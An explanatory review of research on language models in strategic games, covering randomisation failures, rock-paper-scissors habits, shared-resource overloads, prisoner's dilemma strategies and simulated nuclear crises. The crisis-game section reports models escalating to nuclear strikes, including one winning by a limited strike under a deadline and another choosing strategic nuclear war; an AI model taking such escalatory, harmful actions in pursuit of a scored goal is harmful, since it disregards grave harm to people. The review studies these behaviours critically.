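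In Foster's second task, which required no strategic reasoning, he told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, when about 166 would be expected from the stated probabilities. So these models fail to carry out a mixed strategy even when they are given the probabilities.

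More reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's average error, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature did not make any of the open-weight models match the stated probabilities.

Showing the models their own earlier choices didn't help either. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six chose the two letters nearly equally often, but they did so by switching letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time. Gemma 4 produced exactly five of each letter in all 48 of its ten-decision sequences. Fair coin tosses would produce an even split in about 12 of 48 (own calculation).

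### Random numbers as a remedy

The random-number tool nearly eliminated the models' errors in carrying out a stated probability. A model could request a number and choose the named letter if the number was below that probability. Average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, which is close to what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

The tool worked less well in the game, because the models had to decide whether to use it. Haiku used it in 2,139 of 2,160 decisions, and its choices at the two larger prizes were then statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions at the smallest prize but only 7% at the two larger ones, where it kept choosing Top.

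The tool still cut a rival's gain against Gemma 4 from 24.1% to 11.1%, probably because it largely stopped the model from taking the first action on the list when the prizes were equal.

Foster estimated these gains by finding the rival's best reply to half of a model's answers and testing it on the other half. This assumes that the rival has seen many answers to exactly the same prompt, with the actions listed in the same order. A real competitor might know much less, and Foster did not test whether one could learn the patterns during play.

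When the right probabilities are known, a user can give them to the model along with random numbers. Giving the model only a random-number tool is less reliable, because a model that has already settled on one action may never use it.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the habits behind equal frequencies

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six language models with 90 people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 50-round matches against itself and the others.

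A win with Rock gave the winner 4 points and the loser 0, any other win gave 3 and 1, and a tie gave each player 2. The equilibrium with these payoffs is to play Rock a quarter of the time, Paper half the time and Scissors a quarter of the time. Both people and models instead chose the three moves about equally often. A rival could exploit this by always playing Rock, which would earn an average of 2.33 points a round instead of 2 (own calculation). However, the instructions didn't state the exact payoffs, so the players had to learn them during the match.

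People and models differed more in the order of their moves. For 36 of the 90 people and 63 of the 126 model records, the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or tied. These people had varied habits, but the models were more alike. After more than 60% of their losses, many models switched to the move that their previous move would have beaten.

For example, a model that had just lost with Rock against Paper would switch to Scissors. This works if the rival plays Paper again. But a rival who expects the switch can play Rock and win.

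Suppose the model makes this switch after 60% of its losses and chooses each of the other two moves 20% of the time. The rival then wins the next round 60% of the time and loses 20%. Over a long run of losses, the model cycles through Rock, Scissors and Paper, so it plays all three equally often (own calculation). Its overall move frequencies look random even though a rival can exploit the order of its moves.

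Zheng and colleagues also matched the players with two simple programs. The first usually repeated a move that won, and after a loss switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The second usually repeated a move that lost, and after a win switched to the move that loses to the one it had just played. The table shows the player's wins minus the program's.

| Player | Against the first program | Against the second program |
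|---|---|---|
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |
| Models | +4.50 | −6.44 |

The models' habit after a loss helps explain this contrast. After winning with Paper, the first program tends to play Paper again, so a model that switches to Scissors beats it. The second program tends to switch from Paper to Rock, which beats Scissors. The model then switches to Paper while the program switches to Scissors, so the model loses again.

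People adapted to the second program by repeating their winning moves more often, while the models hardly changed. But the models' average is uncertain because each model played only three matches against each program. DeepSeek-R1 lost by an average of 20 wins, and without it the models' average would be −3.7 (own calculation).

### Sharing a limited resource

The El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, extends the need for unpredictability to a group. Everyone wants to go to the bar, but only if it isn't too crowded, and they all decide at the same time. If they all make the same prediction about the crowd, they all make the same choice, and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

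In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than 70% of the agents go, and loses 2 points otherwise. An agent that stays home always earns 1 point.

If 100 agents all go to the bar when it was uncrowded last time and stay home when it was crowded, they will all go in one round and all stay home in the next. They each lose 2 points in the first round and earn 1 in the second, an average of −0.5 points per round. If 69 went and 31 stayed home, the average would be 7.2.

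The agents can all do well with the same policy. If each independently has a 60% chance of going, the bar is too crowded only about 2.5% of the time, and the agents average about 6.2 points (own calculations). Extreme policies can also do well if they differ between agents. For example, 69 agents could always go and 31 could always stay home, although those who stay home would earn much less.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) applied this problem to infrastructure, such as a power supply that can serve only a certain number of devices. Each agent chose to request a unit or wait. An agent earned 1 point for requesting when total requests stayed within capacity, or for waiting when they exceeded it. Otherwise it lost 1 point. The agents saw recent demand but could not communicate.

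The 43 runs had only three or four agents each and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. The main comparison was with agents that request independently with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents. With four agents and a capacity of two, each would request with probability 1/2, so three or more would request in 5 of the 16 equally likely cases, an overload rate of 31.25%.

This may be the safest fair comparison, but the models were told to maximise their own points. The table therefore also gives the overload rate in an equilibrium where all agents randomise in the same way (own calculation).

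| Group | Overload rate | Random at C/N | Random equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, smaller models, capacity 2 | 53.8% | 31.3% | 57% |
| Four agents, larger models, capacity 2 | 72.5% | 31.3% | 57% |
| Three cautious agents, capacity 1 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 50% |
| Three contrarian agents, capacity 1 | 70.0% | 25.9% | 50% |
| Three trend-following agents, capacity 1 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 50% |
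| Three optimistic agents, capacity 1 | 89.0% | 25.9% | 50% |

The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both sets did worse than the safe random policy. But the smaller models' result is close to the expected result for agents that randomise in their own interest, so it doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

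The difference between smaller and larger models is also doubtful. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs differed in other ways, such as the personas in the prompts. Their figures also seem to conflict. An overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of the 20 agents from the experiments with four larger models in a category whose members averaged only 21%. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same runs, even if the twentieth agent contributed in every round (own calculation).

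Personas have a clearer effect, with overload rates in groups of three ranging from 25% to 89%. All the agents in these groups used larger models, so it is unclear whether smaller ones would respond the same way. The cautious groups avoided overloads, but caution can mean long waits. Across all the runs, a quarter of agents requested a unit only 20% of the time, and their longest wait for one averaged more than 70 rounds.

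Mori and Johnson suggest that overloads arise because similar agents see the same history and act together. Their formula shows why this could matter:

variance of total requests = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here p is the probability that an agent requests, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' choices. In the bar example with 100 agents and p = 60%, a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance of attendance about 11 times as large. If attendance is roughly normally distributed, the chance of a crowded bar rises from 2.5% to more than 25%. With four agents, the same correlation raises the variance by only 30% (own calculations).

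However, the groups of three provide little evidence of such coordination. Their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, and the overloads seem to come from agents requesting too often. Three agents who each request 80% of the time, independently, would cause an overload in 90% of rounds (own calculation). Making their timing less predictable would not solve this problem unless they also requested less often.

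Larger groups don't always fail so badly. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could move around and talk to one another, and attendance settled slightly above capacity. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether communication explains the better result. For systems without communication, Mori and Johnson suggest that a language model could set the probability of a request and ordinary software could then make the random choice.

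### Populations that jump between collective states

A group of identical agents may also move together when its incentives change. Qian (2026) tested this in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* with 20 copies of Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 18 rounds, every copy chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Choosing position 0, the target, earned a bonus. A competing reward rose steadily from position 0 to a peak at position 12.

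Agents also earned an extra point for choosing the same position as their neighbours, so the game rewarded some clustering, unlike the El Farol problem.

Qian registered the predictions and decision rules in advance, then ran each of nine combinations of bonus and reward eight times. In the three combinations where the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round of every run. In the other six, they usually gathered at or near the peak.

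When the two incentives were nearly equal, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at the target. Within each run, the agents stayed close together. The variance of their positions never exceeded 4.85 in the 72 runs, whereas an even spread would have given 21.25.

If agents simply choose the highest payoff, we would expect a jump when one payoff overtakes the other. The split between runs is more surprising, because the same model with the same incentives produced opposite collective results. The extra point for staying with neighbours may have helped keep a group in place once it had formed.

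The experiment also included betting markets, in which copies of the model received different clues about a hidden state. The registered claims had the following results.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences in agents' wealth growth match differences in their information | Tested and supported |
| The best-informed agents end up richest | Tested and supported in four of five markets |
| Two agents with identical information end up equally rich | Tested and not supported |
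| A group's distance from the target changes smoothly with the reward and bonus | Not testable, because no combination produced enough spread |
| Cutting the competing reward works better than raising the bonus | Inconclusive, because the test's noise threshold could not be calculated |

The failed prediction shows how identical agents can end up with very different results. They often bet everything on one outcome, so a single random difference between two copies could permanently bankrupt one of them.

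Qian could not test the smooth relationship because the theory applies only to groups whose members remain spread out, so Qian doesn't claim to have disproved it. Qian observed the jumps in the registered experiment, but the registered predictions did not include them.

Qian also suggests, as an exploratory reading, that interventions either move the whole group or do nothing. In one comparison, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 left the agents near the peak, while cutting the reward setting from 0.7 to 0.2 moved them to the target in all eight runs. But the bonus rose by 8% while the reward setting fell by 71%, and only the cut gave the target the higher payoff. A bonus above 8.4 might have worked just as well.

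## Strategies that models write for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike matching pennies or the El Farol problem, the repeated prisoner's dilemma lets two players do well with the same policy. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

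Over many rounds, a player can make cooperation depend on the other player's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Both are extreme policies, yet two players who use them will cooperate throughout.

### Writing the strategy before the game

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method in which models write a whole strategy instead of choosing one move at a time. Earlier research had found that models choosing single moves could miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their moves.

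1. A model writes a strategy in prose, with an instruction to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers call this instruction the attitude.
2. A model converts the prose into a short program that reads the history of the match and returns a move.
3. The researchers collect 25 working programs for each attitude, and all 75 play each other over 1,000 rounds. In a noisy version, each move has a 10% chance of being reversed.
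4. The attitudes compete in a simulated population, where successful ones spread.

The researchers used three prompts. In the default prompt, they described the game directly. In the second, they asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first strategy, and in the third, they disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

The first two models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote neutral strategies that behaved almost exactly like their cooperative ones. Most started by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. The instruction to be aggressive produced most of the contrast between strategies.

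### One step of the selection process

The simulation is a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. It usually starts with 12 players, four of each attitude. A player has an attitude but no fixed strategy, and draws one of the 25 programs at random for each match.

The payoffs of Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, show how one step works (own calculation from average points per round).

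1. Everyone plays everyone else. An aggressor earns about 1.0 from each of its 11 opponents, or 11.0 in total. A cooperator earns 1.0 from each of the four aggressors and 3.0 from each of the other seven players, or 25.0 in total. A neutral player earns about the same as a cooperator.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total. The four aggressors hold 44 of the population's 244 points, so the copied player is an aggressor with a probability of only 18%.
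3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, regardless of payoff.

This step has a 27% chance of reducing the number of aggressors and a 12% chance of increasing it. Otherwise the number stays the same. The process repeats until only one attitude is left. An attitude that dies out can't return, because this version has no mutation. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of being the last one left would equal its starting share, which is a third here.

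### Four Chinese models

In August 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar applied the method to four Chinese models, with 500 runs of the Moran process per condition. GPT-5.4 Mini converted all the prose into code, so differences in coding skill could not be mistaken for differences in strategy. Willis and colleagues had also used a single converter, ChatGPT-4o, in the original study, although Zúñiga Bolívar presents this as a departure from their approach.

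The table shows results for the default prompt. The third column gives the aggressors' average payoff as a share of the cooperators'. The last three columns give the share of runs in which the aggressors took over.

| Model | How often aggressors cooperate with cooperators | Relative payoff of aggressors | Strategy entropy | Takeovers from an equal start | Takeovers from 8 aggressors in 12 | Takeovers from an equal start, with noise |
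|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 43% | 0.00 | 1% | 19% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29% | 61% | 0.22 | 2% | 17% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32% | 70% | 0.73 | 8% | 45% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 73% | 0.88 | 9% | 37% | 42% |

Qwen3-Max's aggressors never cooperated. Against a cooperator, they scored 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004. The cooperator scored 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 999. The aggressors won these matches, but cooperators earned about 3,000 points each when they played each other. Averaged over all three attitudes, the most extreme aggressors earned less than half as much as the cooperators, the lowest relative payoff of the four models.

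Cooperators keep their advantage even when they are rare, but it is smaller against less extreme aggressors, which are therefore harder to displace. With eight aggressors among 12 players, a Qwen3-Max cooperator earns 54% more than an aggressor. For GLM-5.1 the advantage is only 17%, mainly because its aggressors sometimes cooperate with each other, which earns them 1.75 points per round, compared with 1.00 for Qwen3-Max's aggressors (own calculations).

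Adding noise changed the ranking, with Qwen3-Max's aggressors taking over in 44% of the noisy runs, more than those of any other model. Without noise, extreme aggression did badly because the cooperators could sustain cooperation among themselves. Noise makes reciprocal players punish each other for accidents. Two tit-for-tat players whose moves reverse 10% of the time average 2.25 points per round instead of 3, while a constant defector gets about 1.6 from a tit-for-tat player instead of 1.0 (own calculations). The models also wrote new strategies for the noisy game, which may explain part of the change.

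### Zero entropy without identical code

Qwen3-Max's entropy of 0.00 means that, for each attitude, all 25 strategies fell into the same cooperation-rate bin, out of ten. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that they had the same cooperation rate.

Qwen3-Max's cooperators could still have different code. They cooperated in about one round in 1,000 against aggressors and in every round against the other strategies, as both tit-for-tat and grim trigger would. An opponent that defected once and then cooperated would distinguish the two, because tit-for-tat would soon return to cooperation and grim trigger never would. None of the 75 strategies played this way, or the cooperation rates would have differed.

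Different aggressive programs can also behave identically. One might always defect, and another might defect until its opponent had cooperated ten times in a row. Qwen3-Max's cooperators stopped cooperating after one round when the opponent defected, so the second program would never have cooperated with them either.

GLM-5.1 was at the other end of the range, scoring 1.69 after revising its strategies, equivalent to about 5.4 equally filled bins. Not all of this variety was useful. The cooperators' average payoff against each other fell from 3.00 to 2.69, so some of them must have cooperated less. Aggressors took over in 23% of the runs from an equal start, up from 8% with the default prompt.

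Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had already tested four American models in May. Across the two studies, self-revision raised the entropy and the relative payoff of aggressors in all eight models. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt in each study, the correlation between entropy and takeovers is about 0.8 for the Chinese models and 0.7 for the American ones (own calculation).

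The pattern shows that a more varied set of strategies need not lead to a better result for the group. It does not show that diversity causes aggression to spread, because the prompt changes both at once. If no strategy in a library ever cooperates, the library has both low entropy and poor payoffs as a result.

### How firm the differences between models are

Four of the six pairwise differences in takeover rates between the Chinese models are statistically significant. But the test treats each of the 500 simulated runs as an observation, and all the runs for a model and prompt draw on the same 75 strategies. More runs make the estimate for those strategies more precise, but they don't show what would happen if the model wrote another 75. In the May study, Zúñiga Bolívar says that his conclusions apply only to the strategies he collected.

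For the August study, he checked the converter by having DeepSeek V4 convert 8 of each set of 75 strategies again. Takeover rates changed by at most 4 percentage points, and the order of the four models stayed the same. This result is reassuring, but the check was limited because about 90% of the code did not change.

Even this small replacement changed another headline result. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 6 of the 12 combinations of Chinese model and prompt before the new conversion and in 9 after it. All the changes were between cooperative and neutral outcomes, which were often nearly tied. Counting these outcomes is therefore a poor way to compare models, especially as cooperative and neutral attitudes produce such similar play.

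With the default prompt, aggressors took over in an average of 5% of runs for both US and Chinese models. Among the US models, the rate was 2% each for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits the earlier pattern, because its aggressors cooperated with cooperators 63% of the time, more than those of any other model.

### Users who choose among models

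In February 2026, Willis and colleagues released a larger evaluation suite that replaces the prisoner's dilemma with three group games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and split equally. The collective risk game requires half the group to contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. For each game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies with a selfish attitude and 512 with a collective one.

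The suite first measures how each model interprets the instructions, and the same instruction can produce quite different levels of cooperation depending on the model. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT's and 68% for Claude's. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated 14% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT's and 8% for Claude's.

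Selfish strategies for this game were also more alike than collective ones. The average distance between strategies was 0.6 to 0.8 in the selfish sets and 1.3 in all three collective sets, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1. Results for the collective risk game were mixed, so the pattern is not general.

The suite then simulates users who copy the choices of higher earners, and the table shows where the population settled. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

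| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish users dominated every game in groups of 64, which appears to differ from the prisoner's dilemma results. A player in a two-player match can punish the one opponent who defects, but players in these group games see only how many others cooperated, so withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone.

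Group size also changes the incentives. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets 0.50 back in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64 (own calculation). The collapse in large groups therefore reflects the payoffs as well as the strategies the models wrote.

The results for GPT-5.4 Mini depended heavily on the game. Its aggressors took over in only 2% of the balanced prisoner's dilemma runs, but 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game ended up using GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction when groups had 64 members. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and Willis and colleagues present it as an indication of risk rather than a forecast.

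### Models that choose one move at a time

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. The models saw the full history and chose one move per round. They did about as well as the best classical strategies, including tit-for-tat, and behaved similarly, usually opening with cooperation, retaliating after a defection, and sometimes forgiving.

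The evidence on adaptation is much weaker. In another test, the opponent changed strategy mid-match. Singh and colleagues state in their introduction that models adapted less well than people, but their results show the opposite. The best model took 3.7 rounds to recover, while people took 5.4.

The study included only ten people, and some of the reported payoffs look wrong. Under the stated rules, a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37 points (own calculation), but the reported figure is 4.25. If these are points per round, at least one of the figures is wrong. The study can't show whether people or models adapt better.

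A laboratory experiment with 234 people gives better evidence about one model, GPT-5.2. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the model or another person, with different opportunities to chat. Tit-for-tat best described the model's play in every condition. The model cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, but it punished defections for longer than people did.

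People changed their strategies more. Without chat, most either always defected or followed grim trigger. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation against the model (40% of people) and tit-for-tat against another person (also 40%). Anwar and Georgalos caution that cooperation was so common in the chat conditions that their method could not cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperators.

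The resemblance to tit-for-tat can also be superficial. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. The table compares an OpenAI model with tit-for-tat.

| Previous round | OpenAI model cooperates | Tit-for-tat cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 47.3% | 0% |
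| Only the player defected | 32.3% | 100% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 0% |

The two are almost indistinguishable while both players cooperate. The model is more forgiving after an opponent's defection, but less likely to return to cooperation after its own.

### What each method leaves out

Researchers can test a written strategy in situations that a record of play doesn't cover. They can run the code against any opponent and see what it would do after a defection that never occurred in the tournament. A firm can read or reject the code before using it. Written strategies are also cheap, since the model writes each one once and makes no further decisions during the match. The 1,800 strategies in the August study cost $39.90 to generate.

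When a language model plays move by move, researchers have to infer its policy from its choices. Huynh and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated games between four known strategies and used the best classifier to label the play of language models. The classifier can recognise only those four strategies, so the researchers set aside uncertain cases as possible signs of a new one.

A model's written strategy may not describe how the model itself would play. A live agent can react to a message, misread the history, or change its mind after a loss. The coded strategy does these things only if the model anticipated them, and converting the strategy from prose to code can introduce mistakes. Only live play can show how the agent responds to conversation or to situations its written rules don't cover.

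The studies described here used different models, prompts and opponents for written strategies than for move-by-move play, so they don't show how closely a model's play follows its own written strategy. A direct test would have one checkpoint write a strategy and then play move by move, with both facing the same opponents. Some of these opponents should defect once and then cooperate, because many different policies make the same moves until someone defects.

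## Crisis games and other safety dilemmas

The stakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are only points. In a crisis game, the prompt describes a war, a weapon or an unsafe product, and the most extreme action would kill many people if the story were true. Researchers can use such games to test whether serious stakes restrain language models. In some studies the stakes do restrain them, but much less when the rules reward escalation.

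### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, from a ladder of 30 options:

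- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to the positions held before the crisis
- eleven steps without nuclear weapons, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war
- ten nuclear steps, from an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to an attack on the rival's capital and cities.

Each option had a value between −95 and 1000, which the models could not see. The values were 450 for the first actual use of a nuclear weapon, 850 for a threat to destroy cities, and 1000 for full strategic war. The wins in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

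| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Reached 850 | Reached 1000 | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one player reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear step in 40 turns. Two of the steps above 450 are threats, so a few of the 20 games may not include any nuclear use.

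No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

Nuclear moves rarely made the rival back off either. The rival de-escalated 25% of the time after an action on any of the nuclear steps. *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026) and Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026) both apply this figure to nuclear use, but it also covers signals that stop short of it. For actions at 450 or above, Payne's paper gives 18% in one passage and 14% in another.

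### What deadlines changed

Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed the most, with its median highest action rising from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. The other two models' average actions hardly changed. With a deadline, all three models averaged between 180 and 200, so most of the difference between their average levels of escalation disappeared.

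In one game, the player with more territory after turn 15 would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover, and won with a limited nuclear strike. The rules encouraged this, because a rival couldn't retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2's change in behavior resembles Claude Opus 5's switch between risk levels in the AI race, where the incentives also changed.

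The games with and without a deadline also differed in their scenarios, and some of the deadline scenarios urged the models to act. In one, according to the prompt, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction" and success required decisive nuclear action. In that scenario, Gemini 3 Flash chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model did so deliberately.

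Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the story, but he argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likely cause. He also mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those rounds would be close to the right comparison, but he gives no figures for them, and they are not on his list of 21 games.

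### How far the rules explain the escalation

The menu did not force anyone to escalate, but the scoring gave the models little reason to concede. Each turn, the player who chose the higher action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A player who conceded therefore lost ground unless the rival conceded at least as much. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but nuclear use did not in itself count as a loss. A player could win by launching a strategic attack alone, since the game counted the result as mutual destruction only if both players launched one in the same turn.

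The scoring also suited Claude Sonnet 4, which often threatened to destroy cities but never went further. This threat counted as 350 before either side used a nuclear weapon and as 850 afterwards. Once the war had turned nuclear, threatening cities could gain more ground than a strike on the battlefield.

Whether the models were playing to win depends on the scenario. Payne says the code doesn't state an objective, and he assumed a state would want security, with power or territory as a rough measure of it. But the mining scenario made territory the explicit test of victory, and in the alliance scenario the models were told that backing down would look like weakness and drive allies away. A model that took these instructions literally had good reason to keep escalating.

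Accidents pushed the results in the same direction. Each action on a nuclear step had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally moving up one to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that accidents could only escalate and that each model's totals include them. It counts 46 accidents, about 7% of all actions (own calculation).

GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times by accident, after choosing actions worth 950 and 725. Payne says this clearly, although he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach 1000. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat worth 350 into a strike worth 450, so some models may have launched such a strike without choosing to.

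Nuclear use also looks more common when counted by game than by action. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model reached 450 or above in at most 11% of its actions. But an average game had about 31 actions, and if each had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games would include at least one that did (own calculation).

Payne also responds to the objection that the Cold War setting led the models to act out a familiar script. He points out that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently given the same background. This shows that the setting did not lead to one style of play, but it could still have made all three more warlike.

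The study also had no human players. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never faced a scoring rule like this one. People playing the same game for points might also have used nuclear weapons often.

### Nuclear questions without a contest

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) had no rival player and no score. It described 76 crises, with a real nuclear-armed state as the decision-maker, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for a single recommendation: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

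The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7, though almost all of GLM-4.7's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also most often recommended no escalation at all (58%), a split that an average level of escalation would not show.

How much the models differed depended on the question. In the crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers, but no pair differed significantly on whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons.

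The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, about the rate expected if a model chose its most common option 84% of the time on every prompt (own calculation). A single answer is therefore a poor guide to what a model would recommend if asked again.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that differences between states may be strategically appropriate, but their design can't show whether they are. They also tested prompts in which the state's survival was at stake and a nuclear strike was mentioned as a possible response. These prompts led three models to choose nuclear options more often. Payne's deadline scenarios included similar language, which may explain part of the escalation there.

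These rates are for single recommendations, so they can't be compared directly with Payne's figure, which is a share of games. But they do show that newer models usually choose a non-nuclear option when they have a clear alternative and no contest to win.

### National-security experts in the same wargame

Unlike Payne's study, the earlier *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people. In it, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six players in the same wargame, which had 21 possible actions over two moves.

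GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Only some of the differences were toward escalation. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the simulated players different backgrounds and even described some as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to the teams' decisions. When the models wrote out the discussions, the players hardly disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". A simulated team of six was therefore a poor substitute for a human team, whose members might argue.

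Newer models can respond much more strongly to such descriptions, as they did to the persona prompts in the AI race, but they don't always. Payne gave one leader a cautious character and the other an unpredictable one with a taste for risk, and he reports that each model kept its typical style whichever leader it played. The prompts may explain the difference, since the race personas directly described an attitude to risk, while Payne's leaders came with a long biography and a crisis to manage.

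### Safety risks as standard games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, covered a much wider range of safety dilemmas than nuclear war, from autonomous weapons to election manipulation and medical malpractice. They first released the benchmark in February 2026, and the figures here are from the revised version.

The scenario set began with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving a strategic interaction between several parties and matched each one to one or more of six standard two-player games. It then wrote a story for each match and scored the results for realism and correct structure. This left 1,535 scenarios. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two defence ministers must each choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them faster.

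Each of fifteen models made one choice per scenario, with a copy of itself as the other player. The last column shows how often, on average across the models, the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

| Game | The difficulty | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, but the worst happens if neither does | 379 | 77% |
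| Stag hunt | The best option is risky unless both choose it | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
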